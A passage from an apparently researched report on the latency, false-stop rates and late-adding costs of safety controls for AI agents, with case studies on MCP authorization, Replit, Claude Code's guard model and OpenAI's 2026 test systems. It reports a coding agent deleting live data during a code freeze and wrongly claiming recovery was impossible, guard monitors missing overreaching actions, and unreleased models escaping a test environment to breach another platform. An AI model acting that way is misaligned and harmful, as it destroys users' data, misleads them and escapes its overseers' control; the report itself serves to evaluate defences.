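| Six robot guards (Wang and colleagues) | Safe household tasks in a simulator | Total time 0.96 to 4.45 times the baseline | False stops on 1.67–91% of instructions |

The figures are in different units. TRIAD's is for one step, ProvenanceGuard's is for one case, and AgentBouncer's is for a whole task. StepGuard's 7.24% is a share of the total with the guard running, while AgentBouncer's 79% is an increase over the time without a guard.

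The percentage by which a guard slows an agent depends as much on the agent's speed as on the guard's, so a figure measured on one agent is a poor guide to another. StepGuard's 2.5 seconds would add 40% to the 6.31-second run in the ToolFence test, but under 3% to a run of Dai and Wang's coding agent. The coding agent made about 22 tool calls per run, however, so checking each one at 0.6 seconds would add 13 seconds, or 14%.

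A guard can also look fast because it ends tasks early. One of the robot guards had a total time of 0.96 times the baseline because it refused some tasks, and a refused task takes very little time. Added time is therefore hard to interpret without the number of completed tasks.

The same system can perform very differently in different settings. AgentSpec stopped 3.4% of safe instructions to the household robot but 26% of harmless tool calls by the coding agent. It enforces rules that people write, and the robot's rules evidently suited the work better. Most of the results also come from people who developed one of the systems being compared. Joos and Pradel, for instance, had to adapt a competing guard designed for a small set of tools, and the adapted version may perform worse than the original.

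### What makes a check slow or fast

The time a check takes depends most on whether it uses a rule or a model. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports rule-based checks that took between 0.1 and 0.26 milliseconds per call, measured with a stand-in for the language model so that the timings covered only the checks. At 0.26 milliseconds each, checking all 20 of the shop's calls would add about five milliseconds to the case. One check by a 0.6-second guard model takes as long as about 2,300 of these rule-based checks.

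Rules work well only where somebody can say in advance what is allowed. When Joos and Pradel removed the model from AgentBouncer and denied everything that its preset rules didn't cover, the agent resolved 8% of its tasks instead of 73%. Those rules were meant to serve any coding project, and they didn't allow the agent to write its changes to the project's files. Joos and Pradel think rules may be enough for tasks with a known, fixed pattern. Refunds are fairly close to that, since a rule can compare the amount with the order total, although it can't tell whether a photograph shows a broken lamp.

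A team can also apply rules first and use a model only for the requests they don't settle. In an average coding task, AgentBouncer decided on about 28,000 requests to the operating system. Preset rules settled 96.7% of them, and stored answers to earlier questions settled nearly all the rest, so the guard model judged an average of 7.8 requests. At 3.3 seconds per judgment, sending every request to the model would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task. ToolFence also saves time by using a model only for calls that don't match an expected plan. Stored approvals may no longer be right if a file changes after the guard has approved it.

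The number of checks matters most when each one is slow. If the shop applies a rule to 20 calls instead of two, it adds little time. Checking 20 calls instead of two takes 12 seconds rather than 1.2 with StepGuard, and about 100 seconds rather than about 10 with a guard like TRIAD.

Guard models vary by a factor of more than ten, depending on their size and how much they write. The guard in *AgentRedBench* has 142 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and took about 39 milliseconds per tool response on a single processor core. A version about a sixth of the size took 9.5 milliseconds. StepGuard has four billion parameters and writes about 195 tokens per check to explain its verdict.

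*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system whose guard avoids this writing by answering with a single token, allow or block. The guard also reuses earlier processing of text that hasn't changed. The median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds on one specialised chip, not counting network time. This speed has drawbacks. The guard read at most 4,096 tokens in these tests, while the refund case would reach 10,000, and an employee dealing with a blocked refund would get no explanation.

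Guards that make several model calls per check can add much more time. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares defences for agents that learn from stored experience. A small detector added 0.69 seconds per task, while a language model that audited and rewrote the material added 24.34 seconds and about 4,000 tokens.

### Running checks side by side

If the shop wants three independent checks on a payment, taking 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 seconds, running them one after another adds 1.4 seconds and running them at the same time adds 0.6. The fees are the same either way, and so are the false stops, because each check that can block the payment adds its own errors.

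Checks can also run while the agent works, as with the parallel input checks in OpenAI's kit. *The Guardrail Tax*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends discarding the reply if such a check fails. Most messages are harmless, so the waste should be small. According to the post, checking the complete reply prevents the system from displaying text as the model writes it, so a chat can feel slower even if the total time barely changes. Checking the reply in short pieces avoids most of that delay.

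For an agent, this approach suits look-ups better than payments. The refund agent could start fetching a delivery record while a guard is still checking the call, and discard the record if the guard rejects the call. It can't send money before the check finishes. So overlapping saves the most time on the 18 calls that probably needed a guard model least, and a shop that checks only the two payments would gain little from it.

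### Controls that reduce the bill

A safety control can reduce the number of tokens an agent uses. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) counts the tokens an agent needed for all of AgentDojo's tasks under different defences. The agent used 0.84 million tokens with no defence and 0.49 million, or 42% fewer, with tool filtering, which removes tools that a task doesn't appear to need. Four other defences raised the total to between 1.22 and 3.45 million.

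The saving makes sense because the model rereads the list of tools on every turn. Some of it could also come from tasks that ended early because the filter had removed something the agent needed, so the number of completed tasks matters too. Still, the result suggests that narrow permissions, which require some of the deepest changes to a finished agent, can be among the cheapest controls to run. Once the shop has a payment tool that can only refund the original card, no model has to check where each refund is going.

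For the refund agent, a sensible combination would be narrow tools, rules on all 20 calls, a guard model on the two payments and an employee to check the largest refunds. Excluding the employee's check, these controls would add a little over a second per case. They would wrongly stop about 2% of cases if the guard model wrongly stops 1% of legitimate payments and the rules make no mistakes.

### Waiting for people

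The tests in the table ran without anyone to answer approval prompts, so they leave out what may be the longest delay, waiting for a person to respond. Suppose one refund in ten is large enough to need approval, and an employee checks the queue once an hour. Requests that arrive at random times wait 30 minutes on average. Averaged over all refunds, the delay is three minutes, which is 15 times the delay from putting a guard model on every call.

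Very little of this delay is work. If each approval takes the employee one minute, the labour averages six seconds per case. If the employee checked the queue every ten minutes, the average wait would fall to five minutes without any change to the agent. The wait also matters less to the shop if the agent can save the case and handle others in the meantime, although the customer still waits.

False stops make the queue longer if the shop sends them to the same employee. With a guard on all 20 calls and a false-stop rate of 1%, about 26% of cases would need a person instead of 10%. With a guard on only the two payments, about 12% of cases would. A longer queue also makes the employee more likely to stop reading the requests carefully.

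### Which running costs come from adding a control late

A 0.6-second check takes just as long whether the shop builds it in on the first day or adds it later. The guard's fees, its errors on a given set of calls and the minute of the employee's time don't change either. The studies in the table compare agents with and without a control, so they measure the effect of having it. They don't compare an agent built around a control with one that received the same control later.

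Controls added late may still get more of the blame for delays. Someone who has used the 60-second coding agent for months will notice a 79% slowdown when AgentBouncer is added, while someone who starts with the guarded version has no faster one to compare its 108 seconds with. The shop may also have promised customers a response time it measured on the unguarded prototype.

Adding controls late makes the agent slower and more prone to false stops when the existing design forces the team to check more than it otherwise would. Because the prototype's payment tool is unrestricted, the team has to check every destination. The manager's login might also let a call that looks like a simple look-up change an address or an order. If the shop keeps that login, it may feel it has to run the guard model on all 20 calls. That would add 12 seconds to the case instead of 1.2 and raise the chance of a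 false stop from 2% to 18%. The shop can avoid both increases by giving the agent a narrower account, which requires one redesign instead of extra checks on every refund.

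## Whether a control costs more to add later

The shop could replace the manager's login in the first week or after a year of live refunds, and the work may not cost the same. Many people who write about agents take it for granted that the price rises. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. The later a team changes a piece of software, the more parts the change touches and the more it costs.
2. Adding a safety control is a change of this kind.
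3. So a control costs more to add late than to build early.
4. So teams should build their controls early.

Lumenova AI's *Why Retrofitting Agentic AI Guardrails Costs More Than Building Them* (2026) applies the argument to agents. Lumenova, which sells software for controlling agents, warns that a team that starts late has to rebuild identities, permission scopes and audit logs while the agent keeps running. Later in the same piece, it says its own product can be fitted around agents already in service with only minor work. Both statements could be true if they refer to different controls, but then the second premise doesn't hold for controls in general.

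Agentic Congruence's *The guardrail tax you're already paying*, a consultant's newsletter, claims that a team pays once for a control designed in advance but every month for a retrofitted one. Its example is a support team that was supposed to last six weeks after a business-software launch but was still catching bad transactions by hand eighteen months later. But the example compares manual checks with automatic ones. An automatic check added late wouldn't need the support team either, and one built early would still need maintenance.

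The step from 3 to 4 also has a gap. Building a control early is a poor purchase if the team will probably never need it, even if adding it later would cost twice as much. But a control can be worth building on the first day even if it would cost no more later, because it prevents harm in the meantime.

### The hundredfold figure

The first premise owes much of its authority to Barry Boehm, a software engineer who reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the longer they stay in a system. His 1981 textbook turned this into a famous curve that plots the relative cost of repairing a defect against the phase in which a team finds it. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the curve to large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For the larger projects, it rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered. Nobody can check the curve,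 because the companies' data points were never published, and two of the four sources don't make clear whether "cost" means hours or money.

Boehm later narrowed the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design, and said they had added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer to 5 to 1. They also thought that good architecture could greatly reduce the increase in cost, even in large critical systems, by confining most repairs to small, separate modules. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) wrote that the highest published ratio he had seen was 50 to 200 times, for requirements mistakes that reached the field. That figure also came from Boehm, in a 1988 paper with Philip Papaccio.

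Another version of the figure has a much weaker source. In Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering*, first published in 1982, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Writers often credit these numbers to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, Laurent Bossavit, posting as Morendil (2016), found that Pressman's source was a set of course notes from 1981. He adds in *Rubric* that the institute was a corporate training programme, not a research body, and that IBM had renamed it before 1982. Any project data behind the numbers must therefore date from 1981 or earlier.

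Later writers made the source sound more credible than it was. One 2014 conference paper credited a 200-to-1 ratio to "researchers" at the institute in 2009, decades after IBM had dropped the name. The newsletter Computer Things says the IBM study doesn't exist. In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit also describes a chart whose meaning changed when somebody misquoted it. The original claim, that early mistakes cost more the later a team detects them, became a claim that mistakes found in the field cost more the earlier somebody made them.

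The ratio could still be right even though the study is missing. One reader with about 35 years in the industry, some of them at the British computer maker ICL, told Bossavit that he had once owned internal reports with ratios of the same order, and Bossavit asked him for them. The reader also pointed out that a bug in production takes up users' and support staff's time before anybody repairs it.

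In *Lame studies that people quote as fact*, Aitel (2004) attacked a magazine article that applied the 6.5 and 100 multipliers for ordinary bugs to security problems. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) still says that vulnerabilities found after deployment cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix. In AI safety, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defends early hazard analysis partly on the ground that repair costs rise exponentially.

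### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, in fields such as banking, aviation and medical devices. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Developers logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. To get the time per defect, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with. For defects introduced in the same phase, they then compared the repair times of those caught sooner with those caught later.

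Repair times in the study looked nothing like Boehm's curve. Requirements mistakes took a median of 13 minutes to resolve when found in a requirements review, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. The slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes in the review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. Only one comparison showed a difference that was both statistically significant and more than trivial: planning mistakes took 24 minutes in unit testing and 8 minutes in a requirements review.

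This null result rules out a hundredfold rise in repair time in these projects, but it doesn't show that repair time stayed flat. Ten of the published medians are for defects that survived until integration, system or acceptance testing. All ten are between 10% and 154% higher than the median for the earliest phase in the same group. Repair times varied so much that none of the ten differences is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern fits a modest rise better than no rise.

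Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) also reports that defects take longer to fix the later they are found. Across 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project, repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a defect found after four phases would take about twice as long to fix as one found after one. The post adds that finding mistakes early costs money too, which advocates of early work tend to leave out. For example, people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program.

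The 171 projects have serious limits as evidence about agents. The data stop at delivery, so they don't directly cover repairs to live systems. Menzies and colleagues argue that the older reports showed costs soaring even before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their data if it were universal. That is a fair reply to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't help a team that wants to know what changes cost after delivery. Every project also used the same disciplined development process, which the employer of two of the researchers had created and promoted, and a less disciplined team might see costs rise more steeply.

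### From repairing a defect to adding a missing control

Most of these repairs took minutes. About a quarter only corrected documentation, and most of the rest fixed something that a developer had meant to build but got slightly wrong. The shop's missing permissions are different because nobody had designed them. To add them, the shop has to create an account for the agent, write a new payment tool, move live cases across and test the agent again. Jobs of this size are probably rare in a log of ordinary defects, so a median would not reflect them.

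A missing control is closer to a missing requirement. Boehm and Basili name two large sources of avoidable rework, which are hastily written requirements and designing for the normal case first, so that unusual cases come up late and break the architecture. The refund prototype fits the second description because it works for honest customers with ordinary complaints, while most of its controls concern dishonest customers or unusual complaints. But Boehm and Basili give no figure for how much this kind of rework costs.

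*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) expects the cost of fixing an error to rise most steeply once the error has reached the architecture, contracts or deployed data, but describes this as a judgement, not a measurement. Menzies and colleagues make a similar exception. For example, early decisions about the basic design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change, while a team can rework the software for its radar displays or lifts during development.

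The first premise, that a control costs more to add later, is plausible for deep changes but weak as a general rule. For ordinary repairs before release, the better data suggest that a late fix costs between one and three times as much as an early one. For small live systems, Boehm and Basili's figure of five times is a reasonable upper guess. None of these sources measured the cost of adding permissions to a finished agent.

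### Code written by AI

Boehm's first data came from the punch-card era, and Menzies and colleagues suspect that better tools explain part of the difference between his results and theirs. Coding agents could further reduce the extra cost of late changes by making large changes quick, or increase it if the code they write is harder to change.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests this second possibility. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had coding agents carry out each later change twice, once starting from code in which human developers had made the earlier changes and once from code in which the agent had made them itself. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

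Almost all of that loss came from bugs the agents had left in earlier steps. Two-thirds of the starting versions that agents had written themselves failed tests from an earlier step. When the agents' own code passed every earlier test and didn't already solve the next task, they did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better).

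A coding agent could probably replace the manager's login without much of a penalty for adding the control later, if the shop has tests for what the refund agent must do and fixes whatever fails before the work starts. But the changes in the experiment were small, with a median of 17 lines in one file. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) also warns that agents' code can keep passing its tests while becoming harder to extend, and a sequence of three changes may be too short to reveal that.

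People seem to cope with AI-assisted code too. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the result without one. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professionals, and found no systematic difference between AI-assisted and unassisted code in how easily the second group could extend it.

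How much coding agents help also depends on the kind of change. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents a series of requests about the same program. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of requests that extended the program, and notably fewer of those that corrected or contradicted an earlier requirement. Adding a check on outgoing messages extends the program, but coding agents would probably help less with taking the manager's login away from an agent that relies on it, because that contradicts an earlier decision.

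Coding agents also can't do the parts of a retrofit that aren't code. Somebody still has to decide which refunds the retrofitted agent may make without approval, ask the payment company for new credentials, and agree on a date for the switch with the support team.

### Which controls reach into the design

An output filter needs only the agent's finished text. Adding a filter for rude or off-brand replies would cost the shop nearly the same the day before release or two years later. The cap on refund amounts is almost as easy to add. For controls like these, the second premise is close to false.

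The argument that a control costs more to add later is much more convincing for separate identities and narrow permissions, because they change the accounts and tools that the rest of the agent uses. For audit trails, a list of tool calls is easy to add at any time, but a record of who authorised each call is hard to add while the agent uses the manager's login, because the log will show the manager's name for both her own refunds and the agent's. If the shop starts logging in month six, it also can't recover a record of the first five months.

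Undo probably affects more parts of the system than the other controls do. The shop can reverse a change to a customer's address only if the agent saved the old one. To take back a refund, the shop has to hold each payment for a while, perhaps an hour, before releasing it to the bank. Every later step, including the message to the customer, the stock record and the case file, then has to allow for a pending refund. A team that adds undo late has to find each place where the agent treats a payment as final.

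The cost also depends on how many other people have built on the design. The shop can change its agent and payment tool together because it owns both, but the designers of a shared standard can't do that. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) discusses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic released MCP in 2024, and it now supports more than 170,000 tools. The paper distinguishes a practical and an economic obstacle to securing such a standard late. In practice, a secure version has to work alongside old software without interrupting service, and continued support for the old version can itself give attackers a way in. Economically, each company gains little from switching until the others switch too, while the insecure version is already there and costs nothing extra.

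Bucknall and colleagues argue by analogy with the early internet, whose protocols could not verify where a message came from, though they accept that the comparison is imperfect. Their argument still applies on a small scale. If the shop lets ten suppliers connect their own agents to its payment tool, it will have to negotiate with all ten to remove the destination field.

Engineers in system safety, a field that grew out of missile and space programmes, have long taught that safety belongs in the early design. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) says that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made during concept development, requirements and architecture. She argues that designing first and adding protective equipment afterwards is usually more expensive and less effective. She gives no data for the percentage. Even if it is right, a team may still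 be able to reverse many of those early decisions cheaply, especially in software.

Her argument about effectiveness seems stronger. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank protection systems and redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. A payment tool with no destination field eliminates a hazard, while a guard model that inspects each destination is a protection system. The shop can use either at any time, but once the agent works, only the guard model can be added without disturbing it, so a team that adds a control late is likely to choose the guard model. Waiting may therefore lead to a weaker control that costs more to run, even if it costs no more than usual to build.

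Even controls designed at the start may need changes later. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's textbook, observes that accidents often happen when a safe design becomes unsafe because changes to the system or its surroundings break the assumptions of the original analysis. If the shop's agent later starts issuing gift cards, its first-week permissions will have been set without gift cards in mind.

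### A break-even rule

Whether to build a control early depends on more than the late-cost multiple, k. Let E be the cost of building the control early, D the cost of the resulting delay, and p the chance that the control proves necessary. If the team waits and the control proves necessary, the team pays k times E to build it and bears a loss L from whatever went wrong before the retrofit.

A team that builds early pays E + D for certain. A team that waits pays nothing if the control proves unnecessary, and kE + L if it proves necessary, so its expected cost is p(kE + L). Building early is cheaper when:

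E + D < p(kE + L)

Suppose the shop's narrow refund permissions cost $60,000 to build and delay the release by six weeks (the numbers here are invented but plausible). If the agent saves $10,000 a week, the delay costs another $60,000, so building early costs $120,000 in total. The shop thinks there is an 80% chance that it will need the permissions. If it does, it expects to pay $120,000 to add them later, twice the original $60,000, and to lose $50,000 before then. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.8 × ($120,000 + $50,000), or $136,000. The shop should build early, but the expected saving is only $16,000.

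A filter that checks the tone of the agent's replies costs $10,000 to build and delays the release by two weeks, which costs another $20,000. The shop estimates a 40% chance of needing the filter, a late-cost multiple of 1.1 and a loss of $10,000 in the meantime. Building early costs $30,000, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.4 × ($11,000 + $10,000), or $8,400. Even if the shop were certain to need the filter, waiting would cost only $21,000.

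The answer for the permissions depends heavily on k, which is the number with the worst evidence behind it.

| Late-cost multiple k | Cost of waiting: refund permissions (early: $120,000) | Cost of waiting: tone filter (early: $30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rise) | $88,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $136,000 | $12,000 |
| 5 (Boehm and Basili, small systems) | $280,000 | $24,000 |
| 100 (Boehm and Basili, often after delivery) | $4,840,000 | $404,000 |

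The shop should build the permissions first if adding them later would cost more than about 1.7 times as much, a multiple within the range that the better repair data suggest. If the multiple were 100, the shop should build even the tone filter first, along with nearly anything else it might want. People who rely on the hundredfold figure therefore imply that almost no control can wait, though few of them would accept that about a tone filter.

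A control can be worth building early even if adding it later wouldn't cost much more. Lumenova AI describes four agents that talked to each other in a loop for 11 days in November 2025 and ran up a bill of $47,000. A spending cap is a simple wrapper that should cost about the same to add at any time. If it costs $1,000 and delays nothing, building it early pays as long as the chance of such a loop is above about 2%. So the fourth step of the common argument can hold for a control even when the third step fails.

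### If redesign becomes cheaper

Cheaper coding can favour waiting, because it also lowers the cost of the late version. Suppose coding agents cut the cost of building the permissions from $60,000 to $20,000 and change nothing else. Building early then costs $80,000 and waiting has an expected cost of 0.8 × ($40,000 + $50,000), or $72,000, so the shop should wait. The cheaper code saves $40,000 on the early version but $64,000 on the late one, because the expected cost of coding it late was larger to begin with.

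However, faster coding should also shorten the delay. If the six weeks shrink to two, building early costs $40,000, compared with the same $72,000 for building later, and the case for building early is stronger than before. Coding agents therefore favour building early if the shop was mostly waiting for developers, but building later if it was waiting for the payment company's approval.

The delay can also be shorter than the time the work takes. The shop can build the permissions while it replays old cases with a fake payment tool, or release an agent that prepares refunds for an employee to send. If the delay costs nothing, building the permissions early costs $60,000 at the original prices, compared with $136,000 for waiting.

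### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that an early control works as well as a late one, which ignores what the team learns in between. Boehm and Basili wrote that the requirements for many systems emerge from prototypes, and that teams shouldn't classify the resulting changes as avoidable defects. Suppose there is a chance q that the shop's early permissions miss the real problem, so that it still faces the same expected cost as if it had waited. Building early then costs $120,000 + q × $136,000, which is cheaper than waiting only while q is below about 12%. A guard model written before anyone has seen the agent misbehave could easily be wrong more often than that. Narrow access is a safer choice because it depends only on knowing the task.

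Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open its option value. Waiting has option value only if the team is learning something that could change the decision and can still act on what it learns. A team that postpones the permissions but keeps no logs gets little option value. It may also misjudge p, because a control can look unnecessary when nobody has noticed the refunds it would have stopped.

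The shop can also do a small part of the work early so that the rest costs less to add later. Suppose it spends $10,000 at the start on a separate account for the agent and a single piece of code that every payment must pass through, and this lowers the late-cost multiple from 2 to 1.2. If the early work causes no delay, the total expected cost is $10,000 + 0.8 × ($72,000 + $50,000), or $107,600, which is less than the expected cost of building all the permissions early or none of them. It would still cost slightly less than either if the early work delayed the release by a week.

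The rule also applies to each control separately, while teams have to choose among controls on a limited budget. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) reports from seven interviews that developers couldn't implement every security feature in a project because of cost and effort. A team might have five controls that satisfy the rule but money for only two. It should then compare how much each one saves per dollar. For a foundation such as the agent's own account, those savings should include the amount by which it makes several later controls cheaper.

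The rule's most serious omission is the range of possible losses, because L is only an average. An L of $50,000 could mean that the shop will pay out about $50,000 in mistaken refunds, or that it has a 1% chance of losing $5 million after a leak of customers' records. The rule treats these alike, although a small business could survive the refunds but not a $5 million loss. The rule also counts only the losses that the team chooses to include, which may leave out harm to customers.

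Waiting to add a control makes sense when the team can correct a bad decision afterwards, as when the shop repays a customer whose refund went to the wrong card. But a late control can't help people the agent has already harmed irreversibly, and some of those losses can't sensibly be priced, such as the lost privacy of a customer whose home address has leaked. The shop can reasonably use the rule for the tone filter and for small refunds. Before the first live case, it should settle who can see customers' records and how much money the agent can send, whatever it believes about k.

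## What happened when controls were added after release

Research on repair costs provides little information about adding a missing control to a finished agent, but several companies have publicly added one. Their accounts include dates and descriptions of the work, but rarely the amount spent.

The cases below can't show how often late controls fail, because we know about them only because the press saw something go wrong or the company chose to write about it. Teams that added controls late without any trouble had no reason to announce it, and teams that hid an accident are missing too. Incident counts have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has an entry for Replit's deleted database but no record of how many other agents worked on live data that month without deleting anything. A rising count could mean that agents are getting worse or just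 that more of them are running.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released MCP, the common format for connecting agents to tools, without a standard way for a tool server to establish who was calling (authentication) or decide what the caller could do (authorization). The original specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left both outside the core and allowed each client and server to agree on their own method.

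*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this omission to MCP's origins as a local tool, when the server ran on the user's own computer. Pressure to change came when developers began putting servers on the internet, where strangers could reach them.

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the first authorization rules in March 2025, 20 weeks after the original specification. The rules are based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. The program receives a token that grants limited access, and the service checks the token on each request.

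These rules needed a redesign within 12 weeks. They required the client to look for login details at the tool server's own address, which in effect made every tool server issue tokens as well as check them. den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a post by an engineer who had tried to build on the rules, criticized them for making developers write much of the login process from scratch, although most are not security experts. Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, proposed that the tool server publish a short file pointing to a separate login service, so that a company could use the one it already had. Parecki works on identity standards at Okta, which sells such services, but the proposal also allowed open-source ones.

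The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol adopted the split. According to the protocol's changelog, that version also required clients to name the server a token was meant for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

Another part of the March rules lasted longer but was also reversed. The rules recommended that clients be able to register themselves with servers automatically, because MCP connects many clients to many servers whose developers have had no contact with each other. Parecki warned within days that most commercial services would refuse to allow this on their main systems, because it leaves no record of who built the client. The November 2025 version gave preference to another method, in which a client identifies itself with a web address. The July 2026 version formally deprecated automatic registration, marking it for removal 16 months after the March rules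 had recommended it.

The July version made six changes to authorization. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gave developers ten weeks to test it and warned that it would break existing software. Most of the disruption came from a separate redesign that lets any copy of a server answer any request, rather than from the authorization changes. That redesign also made it easier to add a control that asks users to confirm an action. Previously, a server had to hold a connection open to ask the user a question during a tool call. Now it can reply that it needs an answer, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A product head at the database company Supabase said that its tools could now ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

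Nobody has published how much money it cost to add these controls. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the protocol's July version, reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Developers also take time to adopt new rules. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

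Many server owners have not adopted the rules at all. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, and 3,233 of them (41%) let anyone use their tools without identifying themselves. Another 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, with names, phone numbers and addresses.

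*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' data. The samples differ, and servers that outsiders can fully audit are probably more open than average. Among servers with OAuth, Zhou and colleagues could test 119 from end to end, and they found at least one flaw in each.

If Anthropic had held MCP back for 20 weeks to write authorization rules, it might well have written something like the March version, because people found that version's flaws by trying to use it. This supports the case for learning from use before adding controls. But a much simpler rule, that a server on the internet must refuse callers without some credential, did not depend on getting OAuth right and would have reached developers before they had thousands of servers running.

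### Replit's coding agent

Replit lets people build and publish an app by describing it to a coding agent. In July 2025, an app's author and its customers could be using the same database, so a change made while testing could affect live data. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that having a single database had kept changes simple.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app this way when the agent deleted his live data, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that it had never occurred to the team that the preview and the live app shared a database. The warnings were instructions to the model and did not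 restrict its access to the database.

Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation, in a post that NDTV reproduced. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reported that his engineers had already started separating development databases from live ones that weekend. Masad also announced better ways to restore old data and a mode in which the agent could only plan. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

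A second database is quick to create, but the two then have to stay compatible, which wasn't a problem with one shared database. Suppose an author adds a phone number column to the customer table in the development database. When the author publishes the new version, the live table needs the same column and has to keep its existing customer records. Replit therefore had to build automatic migrations, which compare the two databases and apply the differences. It chose a fixed software tool for this, so the changes don't depend on a model's judgment during publishing.

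Replit first offered the separation as a test version for new apps, then extended it to everyone. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* ties the change directly to Lemkin's case. Replit's documentation page *Development and production* explains that newer systems create the live database automatically, while owners of older databases have to switch it on when they publish. Some things, such as small programs stored inside the database, don't carry over.

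Users also pay metered charges for their live databases, including for the stored history that lets them restore an earlier state, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. The separation protects against only one kind of accident, because a user can still publish a bad change to the live database. This is presumably why Replit improved its backups at the same time.

### Claude Code and approval fatigue

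Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already had a control in place when it came out as a preview in February 2025. It could read a project's files freely, but it asked the user before editing a file or running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. It blamed approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "yes" without reading them.

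The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97. To measure fatigue, we would need to know how many harmful actions people approve, which we can't work out from the overall approval rate. Fatigue is still a reasonable concern, and not only in coding. Parecki (2026) uses the phrase "click-through fatigue" for the login screens on which employees give AI tools access to one company system after another.

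Anthropic recognized without a public accident that the prompts were a nuisance and a weak safeguard. Some users had switched them off altogether. In October 2025, eight months after the preview, the company added a sandbox in which the operating system limits the folders and websites the agent can reach. The agent now asks only when it needs something outside those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer eight, which is few enough that they might read each one.

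In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, in which a guard model checks actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to do the work. After repeated blocks, the agent hands the decision back to the user.

Anthropic reported that the guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which by the earlier formula means about an 8% chance of at least one false stop in 20 checks. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%. Anthropic recommends the mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but not as a replacement for careful review where mistakes could do serious harm. That seems right, because people who read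 each command carefully would lose some protection by relying on the guard instead.

Anthropic did not have to rebuild the agent to add either the sandbox or the guard model. Claude Code had stopped before risky calls since the preview, so Anthropic could have the guard model judge the calls at that step. This makes the guard model closer to iteration than to a retrofit. Users do have to do some setup, because a sandbox that is too restrictive will stop a project from installing the software it needs.

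### OpenAI's research systems in 2026

OpenAI heavily used its internal systems for training and testing models long before it strengthened them. In July 2026, unreleased models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* notes that these models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them.

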